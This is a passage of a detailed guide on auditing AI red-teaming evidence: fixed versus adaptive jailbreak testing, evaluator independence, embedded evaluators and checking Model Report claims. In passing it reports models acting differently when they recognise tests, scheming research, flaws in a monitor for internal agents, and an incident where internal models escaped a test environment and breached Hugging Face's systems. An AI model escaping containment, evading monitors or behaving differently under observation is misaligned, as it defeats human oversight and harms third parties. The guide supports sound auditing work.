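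An auditor can check for this by placing a sample of the requests in realistic conversations and comparing the refusal rates. The auditor should also read some of the model's written reasoning, if the provider makes it available. Recognition that the model doesn't write down is harder to find. Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need access to a model's internals to deal with it. A company that only replays prompts through a public interface doesn't have that access.

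### What fixed sets do well

The 20,000 prompts are still useful. A fixed set gives every model the same questions, costs little to run and lets another team repeat the test. According to *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), the purpose of safety benchmarks is to provide common conditions for comparing models. Adaptive exercises are much harder to compare. If one red team breaks a model in six hours and another team takes sixty to break a different model, the second model may be safer or the second team may be less skilled.

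Fixed sets are especially good at catching regressions, old weaknesses that return after an update, and developers use them for this. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and also ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attackers. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison between versions is useful, but the improvement would be less impressive if testers had found most of the jailbreaks on the older model, because the developers would have had time to train against them.

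Failing a fixed test is more convincing evidence than passing one, because a model that can't resist known prompts has a problem, however artificial those prompts are. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 kinds of hazard.

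Vanschoren wrote the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, though it presents his own view and not the Commission's. He concludes, with some reservations, that safety benchmarks could help decide which models pose systemic risk under the AI Act. They test directly for harmful behaviour, whereas capability scores show what a model might be able to do, so they could flag a model with moderate capabilities that readily helps with a weapon. To save money, he would run the expensive safety benchmarks only on models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses.

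Vanschoren writes that cybersecurity benchmarks are fairly mature, but that those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage and developers lack common standards. He warns that static safety benchmarks "will become obsolete as models advance" and suggests updating them about every six months. He considers red teaming by human experts indispensable because it can uncover weaknesses that fixed questions miss. A provider could cite Vanschoren to justify including a replay of old attacks in a wider assessment, but not to justify submitting the replay alone.

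*AJAR* (2026) explains that fixed suites standardise the attacker's goals and the labels for success but don't model an exchange that changes as it goes along. Updating the list of prompts can't remove this limitation.

### A design that combines the three

The replay of old attacks is worth keeping, but it should not be the only test. The figures below are suggestions for the contest provider, and a company with a weaker or less widely used model could reasonably do less.

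| Part | What happens | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Static replay | The provider runs all 20,000 prompts on every version, and sends each of the 12 earlier successes 50 times | Known attacks have not started working again |
| Private, refreshed set | A third party runs recent attacks and paraphrases that the provider has never seen | The model's resistance extends beyond the published prompts |
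| Time-boxed adaptive exercise | Two specialists with automated tools attack the finished product for ten working days | Skilled attackers with this much time and access found nothing, or needed a stated number of hours |

The provider should use the same grader for the replay as for the original test, because a new grader could create the appearance of a regression or hide a real one. If the provider must change the grader, it should use the new one to regrade the old responses. It should also compare results prompt by prompt, because 12 attacks could succeed against each version even if the newer version fixed all 12 original weaknesses and introduced 12 others.

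The private set needn't be large, but it has to be varied, with about 300 independent prompts for any harm on which the provider sets a 1% limit. AILuminate already mixes public and private prompts to make gaming harder. But once the prompts have passed through the provider's servers, the third party has only the provider's promise that nobody will train on them, so it should move used prompts into the static replay and replace them with attacks that appeared after the last test.

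In the adaptive exercise, a protocol agreed beforehand fixes everything except the attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends telling human testers about the defences, since security shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance. The time limit deserves scrutiny because a four-hour exercise might well have found nothing in the ChatGPT safeguards that the British team got past in six hours, and one attack in Anthropic's later bounties took 100 hours. Two people working ten eight-hour days have 160 hours, which is a respectable amount but less than a well-funded group could put in.

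If the replay of old attacks and the adaptive exercise give different results, the provider's claims about determined attackers should be based on the adaptive exercise. A jailbreak that a specialist found on the third day still counts, even if every replayed attack failed.

### When to test again

Small changes in training can alter which attacks work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared models that differed in their safety training data and measured how closely their weaknesses matched, prompt by prompt. The correlation was 0.821 on 1,212 human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench, so mostly the same prompts worked, but only 0.390 on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak. The main comparison used three base models and one alternative set of safety data, but it gives a provider good reason not to assume old results apply to a retrained model, even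 if the overall success rate looks the same.

A workable rule for the contest provider would have four triggers:

1. **Any change to the model, its instructions, filters or tools:** run the static replay before release.
2. **New safety training, a new filter, new tools or wider access:** also run the private set and a new adaptive exercise before release.
3. **A new attack method that works on a comparable model:** have a specialist adapt it to this model within ten working days.
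4. **Six months without any of these:** refresh the private set and repeat the adaptive exercise, because the attackers will have changed even if the model hasn't.

The provider should also bring the adaptive exercise forward if the private set's success rate is higher than the replay's by a margin the provider fixed in advance. It should put an expiry date on each result. An auditor who opens the file in May 2027 and finds only the replay from autumn 2026 can then see that the evidence is out of date, without having to prove that the model has become less safe.

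## Judging whether the testers were qualified and independent

When two specialists attack a model for ten days and report no serious weakness, the result is reassuring only if they were able to find one and free to report it. Auditors can't determine either from the attack logs, so they have to find out what the testers knew about the risk, who paid them, what the provider let them see, and who had final approval of their report.

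### What Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires

With two exceptions, a provider's own evaluations are not enough under the Code of Practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the core duty of Appendix 3.5, which is to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

Providers of similarly safe or safer models can be exempt from using outside evaluators, but the exemption applies to one risk at a time. A provider that is exempt for cyber offence may still need outside evaluators for biological weapons.

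The other is for a provider that looked for qualified evaluators early and could not appoint any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The provider must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. An auditor should check when the call opened and what it offered. If the provider opened it a month before launch, or the contract prohibited publication, the lack of applicants is weak evidence that no qualified evaluators exist.

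To be adequately qualified, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, as well as technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They also need appropriate information security, and must agree to protect any commercially confidential information they need to access.

The Code's glossary defines independent external evaluators as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and being free from its control. This is stricter than the NIST framework, under which a colleague from another team can do the assessment. A testing firm can be paid by the provider without depending on it financially. A firm that earns 2% of its income from the provider can afford to lose the contract, but one that earns 60% probably can't. The Code sets no limit on this percentage, so an auditor should ask for it.

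The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* bases the role of external evaluators on Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Article 55(1)(a) requires adversarial testing, and the Act's recitals allow internal testers to do it. A provider could therefore meet the adversarial testing requirement with its own staff and still fall short of Appendix 3.5.

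### Who evaluated the model in the contest case

Suppose the contest organizer sold the 20,000 prompts to the provider. The provider was still the evaluator, because it chose the model version and settings, ran the prompts, supplied the grader, confirmed the 12 successes with its own staff and drew the conclusion. The replay was therefore an internal evaluation, although the provider might describe it as "third-party red teaming" because outsiders wrote every attack.

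The contestants may well have been independent of the provider, but most never attacked this version of the model, and none reached a conclusion about it. The vendor can confirm where the prompts came from, but not the 0.06% attack success rate, because it did not see the provider's test.

The vendor could become the evaluator by running the attacks itself, deciding what counts as a success, grading the responses and writing the conclusions. It would then need people who understand each risk it tests, and its finances would matter much more, because a vendor that hopes to sell the provider next year's prompts has a reason to avoid an embarrassing result. The provider could instead hire a separate evaluator and hand over the contest prompts as a starting point.

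A cheaper arrangement is to let outsiders review the provider's logs. They could read a sample of the 19,988 unflagged responses and find successful attacks that the grader missed. This would be useful, but closer to an audit than to independent testing, because nobody outside the company would have tried a new attack.

### How the AI Office wants to score evaluators

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on 21 October. The European Commission says evaluators should have domain expertise and the skills to evaluate systemic risks, and should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

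Participants gave positive feedback but also raised questions and concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Code's definition most needs detail on these two kinds of independence, since it has no threshold for either. The report sets out the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops, so a provider that cites it should say which version it used.

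A score suits independence better than a yes or no, because most evaluators have some tie to the industry. Auditors should look at this score separately from the score for qualifications. If the two were added together, an evaluator's excellent record in biology could make up for its financial dependence on the provider, and an auditor could miss the problem they most need to know about.

The workshop participants knew the subject well and had an interest in the outcome. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited people with experience of high-quality evaluations, including red teaming, or a record of influential work on governance. Some could later be scored under the system they discussed. According to the call, the workshop did not cover requirements for the AI Act's scientific panel or for the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint under Article 92,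 so a good score would not qualify an evaluator for either role.

### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) links to early uses of the standard by Transluce, METR and SecureBio.

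Section 2.2 of AEF-1 rules out organisational or financial control of the evaluator by the company that provides the system. For most conflicts of interest short of control, AEF-1 relies on disclosure. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts, including equity stakes and evaluation staff who also work for the provider or a direct competitor. Evaluators can publish the standard's checklist with their reports.

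In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the rules are full of loopholes and lag behind ordinary practice in medicine and science. His first example is that the question about simultaneous employment misses people who have just left a company, recently consulted for it or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

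Bak-Coleman found a case in METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, so METR did not conceal the talks, but an auditor who read only the checklist would have missed them. In another case, a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a report evaluating OpenAI, and its checklist did not show the earlier job.

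Another gap is that Section 2.2 covers control by the company under evaluation but not by its rivals, who might profit from a harsh report. OpenAI's rival Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Under the rules of two American heart associations, a panel member with ties to a competing company may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

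He also objects that the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that donors to evaluation groups can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. None of the checklist's specific prompts would catch the conflicts in his invented example. In it, an evaluator gives his shares in a company to his sister, accepts a job offer from the company during the evaluation, and takes money from a charity run by his father, who was asked to invest in the company.

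Bak-Coleman published the post on 3 December 2026, after people involved in the project responded to an earlier post by pointing him to AEF-1. The Forum's September letter already addresses part of the criticism. It calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies and to have funding that continues even if their findings are unflattering, and it concedes that "far more work will be necessary". But the letter is an appeal to companies, and an evaluator can follow AEF-1 without meeting all of the letter's conditions.

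An auditor can easily close the gap in the employment question by asking about the last four years and about job offers. The problem Bak-Coleman raises about future access is harder to solve. An evaluator that wants to be invited to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the provider, even if it owns no shares and takes no fee. Disclosure does not remove that incentive as long as the provider chooses its evaluators.

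The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so companies would no longer choose their own. Companies would fund the system through fees, but evaluators would have less reason to please any particular company. The fee structure is opt-in, however, so a company that feared a bad result might stay out. The proposal needs action by Congress and would not directly affect how providers choose evaluators for the EU.

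### From a chat window to an employee's laptop

A qualified and independent tester can still miss a weakness if their access is limited. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes four levels of access to a model. Charnock and colleagues describe a further kind of access that extends to the company behind the model.

| Access | What the tester gets | What it would add in the contest case |
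|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | New attacks, paraphrases and repeated tries |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as activations or the probabilities of possible outputs | Signs that a model which refused once was close to answering |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model without copying its parameters | A version trained to stop refusing, which shows what the model knows |
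| White-box | Full access to the model | Checks that do not rely on the provider's systems |
| Employee-like | Internal systems, staff and documents | Whether the contest prompts were in the training data, and what the release committee knew |

Tlaie and Farrell classify red teaming as a black-box method. Black-box access is enough to test whether someone with an ordinary account can get help with a cyberattack. But to test whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge, outside testers need the version with few safeguards, as the provider's own team does.

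According to Charnock and colleagues, most external evaluations so far have tested versions of a model through an API, which lets a program send requests to the model. In some cases, the developer supplied a variant without the usual refusals. The evaluators still could not see how the company used the model internally or whether anyone acted on a warning.

Testers with employee-like access may not have access to the model's parameters. A tester might be able to read the company's incident reports but not modify the model. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of what the tester could use, because "deep access" in a press release is too vague.

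### Evaluators inside the companies

In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that on-site evaluations were the preferred format but were not feasible at the time. METR carried out the first one at a frontier developer, Anthropic, in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

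METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They were investigating an incident in which OpenAI's internal models escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to delegate substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

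In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment, and xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support. Martino Lena reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that, days earlier, Anthropic had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Lena accepts that both decisions may have been made in good faith, but argues that safety should not depend on a company's goodwill.

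Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR's money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies.

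Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

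METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

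That table is useful because it shows which conclusions rest on evidence that outsiders cannot check. A regulator with the power to demand documents could ask Anthropic for the originals, but an investor or a customer still has to trust METR's judgement.

The arrangement did leave METR free to disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Public disagreement on a point that matters to the company is better evidence of independence than a statement of principles, though one example cannot show what METR would do if it found something much worse.

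SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

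SE Gyges wrote this in September, before the terms were public and before METR's reviews came out. The terms answer some doubts about publication but not the one about authority, because METR can't force Anthropic to change anything, either through its reports or by being in the building. The comparison with bank supervisors, which Anthropic also makes, fails here because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

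Embedding may also conflict with the Code's definition of independence. An evaluator that works on the provider's laptops, in its offices and with its tools relies on the provider for its daily work, but it is unclear whether that amounts to "operational dependence". If it does, the evaluators with the best access could fail the definition. Under a sensible reading, the answer would depend on whether the provider can use the arrangement to influence the findings, for example by withdrawing access after a critical draft.

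### What the evaluators want from the arrangement

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses too much. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. Apollo cites the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development than a final test would have covered.

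Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. The principles deal with scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, but the approach would also suit the contest provider. The provider might claim that people with a consumer account can't get usable instructions for a chemical weapon. An outside team could try to disprove that, and the number of prompts in the contest file would no longer matter much.

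Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right matters most when access is worse than expected, because the evaluators can then say so instead of publishing a weak result without explanation.

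Charnock and colleagues recommend going further, with continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers would have to give evaluators any additional information they ask for or share a specific reason for refusing. A named senior employee would be responsible for the response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. These recommendations concern a company's internal use of AI, but a record of refused requests would be equally useful for testing safeguards against misuse.

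The AI Office plans an online workshop on embedded evaluation for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about how long evaluators should stay, on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a report, how to resolve disputes over scope, and whether a regulator should grade embedded evaluators. It also raises cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators, which would address the job talks that Bak-Coleman describes. Until the AI Office takes a position, a provider can't claim that an embedded team meets an official EU standard for such work.

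Many of the people who favour embedded evaluation have something to gain from it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as IT之家 reported, had to reassure investors about safety. Apollo was working to become an embedded evaluator when it argued that companies need them. Several signatories of the Forum's letter run testing organisations, and the AI Office would get better information without running every test itself. Critics' interests are less obvious, but they can gain readers by giving a blunt verdict instead of a cautious one.

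These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but not to dismiss them. Apollo is right, for example, that testing a finished model doesn't let anyone observe how it behaved during training.

### When access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the objection in its title and discusses how to make the results of outside access useful. In the OpenAI investigation, for example, the investigators were on the premises, but they had six days and could not query the model. The statement "independent experts examined our systems on site" would have been true but would have omitted both limits.

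Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests are important alongside access. Hugging Face was itself in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, but repeatability matters whoever does the testing, because nobody can find the mistakes in a test that only one team can run.

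Outside testers may also inherit the provider's choices about scoring. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious and defensible, but such standards remain the provider's even when external experts grade the answers. In the contest case, an outside team that used the provider's automatic grader would miss the same successes as the provider.

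Regulators and auditors therefore need separate evidence that the testers had access, that they used it to test the claim, and that the results support the claim. A contract can establish only that the testers had access.

### Questions to put to any tester

*Audit Cards* (2025) warns that selective reporting can make even technically rigorous evaluations misleading, and that companies have strong incentives to influence the reporting. The auditor should put the questions below directly to the testers, whether they are a contest organizer, a commercial testing firm or an embedded team, because the provider may not know the answers or may prefer not to give them.

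**Payment and other ties**

- Who paid for this evaluation, and could the amount have changed with the findings?
- What share of your income in the past year came from this provider, from its competitors and from people with large stakes in either?
- Has anyone on the team worked or consulted for the provider or a competitor in the past four years, or discussed a job with one during the evaluation?
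- Do team members or their close relatives hold shares in an AI company, and did anyone withdraw from the work for that reason? Apollo Research, for example, excludes staff with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation.
- Do you sell the provider anything else, such as attack prompts or monitoring software?

**Control of publication**

- Who decided on the final wording, and may the auditor see the draft that went to the provider?
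- What did the provider remove or delay, on what grounds, and did any conclusion depend on it?
- Are you free to answer these questions, or does your contract restrict you?

**Access**

- Which version of the model did you test, with which safeguards, and how did you confirm this?
- What did you ask for and not get, and what reason did the provider give?
- Could the provider watch your attacks as you made them, or change the model while you were working?
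- What would you have tested with another month?

**Expertise in the risk**

- Who judged whether a dangerous answer would work, and what have they done in that field?
- Which weaknesses of this kind has the team found in other models?
- Who defined success, and did you check the grader yourselves?
- Which risks in the provider's filing were you not qualified to test?

A good tester will have an answer to the last question. If a team of four says it was equally qualified to test for risks from chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, the auditor should ask which member did the chemical weapons testing.

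## Building and auditing the evidence file

Most people who judge a provider's testing do so from a file, without meeting the testers or watching an attack. For a signatory of the Code of Practice, the core of that file is the Model Report, in which the provider tells the AI Office what risks its model poses, how it tested for them and why it went ahead with the model. The provider also keeps supporting records, which the AI Office sees only if it asks for them.

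### What the Code requires in the file

Samwald and colleagues set out the contents of the report in Measures 7.1 to 7.5 and the supporting records in Measure 10.1. These parts matter most for adversarial testing:

| Part of the file | What the signatory has to supply |
|---|---|
| Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | A detailed justification for accepting the risk, including safety margins; foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold; how the company made the decision |
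| Results (7.3) | All evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the tasks, the way the tests ran, the scoring and the elicitation |
| Samples (7.3) | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any others that materially inform the understanding of a risk |
| Safeguards (7.3) | Every safety mitigation, how it meets the robustness requirement, and its limitations |
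| External reports (7.4) | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, and the reasons for choosing the evaluators or for having none |
| Records on request (10.1) | Detailed descriptions of the evaluations and safeguards, key decisions, and reasons for relying on a particular method |

Test results alone can't supply the justification in Measure 7.2. The contest provider can report that 12 of 20,000 prompts succeeded, but it must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and name the conditions that would invalidate that argument. A monitoring team could check a condition such as "a new attack method works on more than 1% of weapons requests", but "the threat landscape changes significantly" is too vague to hold the provider to.

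Because the rule on results covers "all" of them, a provider that ran the replay three times with different filter settings can't report only the best run, unless it can argue that the other two were irrelevant to understanding the risk. The provider makes that judgement itself, at least at first. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model, and the replay covers only one side of this comparison.

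Five random samples let a reader see what the prompts look like and whether the labels make sense, but they will hardly ever expose a grader that misses successes. If about 92 of the 20,000 responses were really successes, as the auditor estimated in the hypothetical case, five samples would have only a 2% chance of including one. The AI Office would need about 650 samples for a 95% chance. The Code lets it ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further samples but doesn't specify who draws them, so a careful reviewer would choose the row numbers instead of letting the provider do it.

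A provider can supply those samples only if it has kept them. Providers must keep documentation under Measure 10.1 for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, but the measure lists descriptions of the evaluations, including results, and doesn't mention raw logs. A provider could therefore keep its description of the replay for the full ten years but delete the responses much earlier, and nobody could then recheck the grading. The measure also states the retention rule before it lists key decisions and reasons, so the ten-year requirement may not cover those.

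External testing complicates log-keeping. One developer reports that it neither logs nor retains outside testers' inputs and outputs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). This protects the testers' methods and makes it harder for the developer to tune the model to their attacks. But the testers then have to keep the logs themselves, and the contract should require it.

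Providers normally give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, redacted only where national security law requires it. A provider acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report at once. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding but not the test results, so the office may wait three weeks for the evidence behind the provider's decision. Providers must update the report when something materially undermines their justification, including a development that makes earlier evaluations less representative of real use. They must normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. Each update includes a version number and a changelog.

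### What financial auditors mean by enough evidence

Accountants have been auditing for much longer than AI evaluators have. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that auditors use in many countries, and its standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, requires evidence to be both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, which depends on how relevant it is to the claim and how reliable it is. An auditor may need less evidence if it is of higher quality, but a larger amount of poor evidence may never be enough.

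The contest provider has plenty of evidence, but another 20,000 prompts of the same sort would not make it more relevant if few of them concern systemic risks. Its reliability is also weak, because auditors generally put more trust in evidence that comes from an independent source, that they obtained directly, or that is an original document. A spreadsheet that the provider's staff exported from their own system is none of these. Auditors often use such material, but they first have to check that it is accurate and complete.

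The standard is under revision. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* include a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment and put more emphasis on the purpose of each audit procedure. The proposals use principles rather than technology-specific rules and are open for comment until 15 December (IAASB, 2026). They cover audits of financial statements, so they don't explain how to interpret adversarial testing records such as jailbreak logs.

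Auditors also distinguish two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states the conclusion positively, for example that a figure is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the figure is wrong. This second wording is risky in AI testing because a hurried reader may take it to mean that attackers found no weaknesses in the model, when it refers only to the auditor's limited review of the provider's file.

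Auditors can apply much of their usual routine to a test log. They can recount the entries, trace figures to their source, repeat procedures and look for missing entries. The conclusions they usually draw from these checks are harder to carry over to adversarial testing.

An AI auditor may first have to write the audit criteria, whereas a financial auditor compares the accounts with published accounting rules. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adapts the financial model to algorithms in this way. For New York City's law on hiring software, it derives criteria from the text of the law and from practical experience of testing. These criteria cover governance and risk assessment as well as the statistics that the law requires.

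A financial auditor can check a random sample of a company's 2026 invoices and draw a conclusion about the rest, but adversarial testers can't randomly sample the attacks that people will try in 2027 because nobody has a list of them. Financial auditors can also disregard errors too small to influence a reader's decisions, whereas even one set of usable weapon instructions may be unacceptable. And last year's accounts stay closed, while the provider may change its filter at any time after the test.

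An auditor could therefore give reasonable assurance that the provider ran these prompts on this version and recorded the results correctly. Probably no one could currently give the same assurance that a model will resist determined attackers.

### Auditing a single sentence

Suppose the contest provider's Model Report contains this sentence: "We tested the release version against 20,000 adversarial attacks, of which 12 (0.06%) succeeded, and we have fixed all 12." An auditor with access to the logs and the model can check it in a few days. The sentence could be wrong about the version, the number of attacks, the number of successes or the fixes, and each needs its own check.

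The auditor traces the number in the report back to the table it came from, then to the grader's output, then to the raw responses. There should be 20,000 responses, each with its own identifier, time and text. Perhaps there are only 19,400, because 600 requests timed out and the grader labelled the empty responses "not successful". Excluding them hardly changes the rate, which still rounds to 0.06%. But the report has counted 600 attacks as resisted when the model never answered them, and if the longest and most elaborate prompts were the ones that timed out, the provider has unknowingly left out its hardest tests.

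An auditor who works back from the report can't find a test that the provider left out of it. To find one, the auditor has to start with records that the safety team didn't prepare for the audit, such as the computing bills or the server's usage log, and check them against the report. If these records show a second replay in the same week, the auditor asks for its results. The run may have crashed, or it may have produced 31 successes that nobody reported.

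The auditor next checks whether the tested version matches the released one. Measure 7.1 requires the provider to describe the versions it releases, the differences in their safeguards, and the system prompt. The auditor compares these descriptions with the configuration in the log, preferably using a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files, because people use names like "release candidate" loosely. If a team tested on 3 March and changed the system prompt on 9 March, it did not test the release version, though the difference may be harmless.

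The auditor then reruns a sample on the tested version, with the original settings and grader. If the provider has deleted that version, the auditor should record this as a limit on the audit. Suppose the auditor picks 300 prompts at random from those that failed in the original test and sends each once. At a true success rate of 0.06%, the chance that two or more succeed is under 2%, so two successes would be good reason to suspect that the setup has changed. Matching results would show only that the measurement is repeatable. A grader that can't recognise an acrostic will miss it again, so people still have to read some of the responses.

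The claim about the fixes usually takes longest to check. For each of the 12 successful attacks, the auditor looks for a record of the cause, the intended fix, the date, and a retest on a version that includes the fix. One clean retest proves very little. If an attack used to work 20% of the time, it has to fail 14 times in a row before the chance of that happening with an unchanged model drops below 5%. If it used to work 5% of the time, it has to fail 59 times in a row. The auditor should also have someone test a reworded version of the attack, in case the provider only blocked the original text, and confirm that the fix reached the version customers use.

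Finally, the auditor reads the minutes of the release decision to check whether the people who made it had these results at the time. An internal auditor may already have done some of this work, since Measure 8.1 requires signatories to make somebody responsible for providing assurance to the board or a similar body. The external auditor can start from the internal auditor's working papers and repeat a few of the checks to see how far to trust the rest.

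If everything matches, the sentence is accurate. The provider still has to show that 20,000 single attempts were a suitable test, because tracing cannot establish that.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026

Developers send Model Reports to the AI Office, so outsiders mostly see risk reports and system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards to the public. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Information missing from the public documents may therefore still be in the confidential Model Report.

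In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The report isn't about jailbreaks, but it has the same parts as a jailbreak evidence file, including a claim, data and an argument connecting them. METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to additional non-public material. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

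Part of Anthropic's case was a survey about how people used the model. METR judged that the results gave little evidence about overall risk because of the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, the same mistake as counting a timeout as a refusal. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it.

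METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in a key domain. An auditor should judge the model's safety separately from the quality of its file, because a safe model can have a poor file. A company that learns it can pass with a poor file has little reason to write a better one for the next, more dangerous model.

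METR also handled revisions well. Anthropic planned changes to its report in response to METR's review, and METR published both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what the report lacked before the reviewers commented on it.

Outside reviews differ greatly in depth, even when they concern the same document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the company's August report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. When METR reviewed the section on automated research, it also had extensive non-public data. Both are METR reviews of the same report, but reviewers who have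 only the internal report can't trace its figures to the logs.

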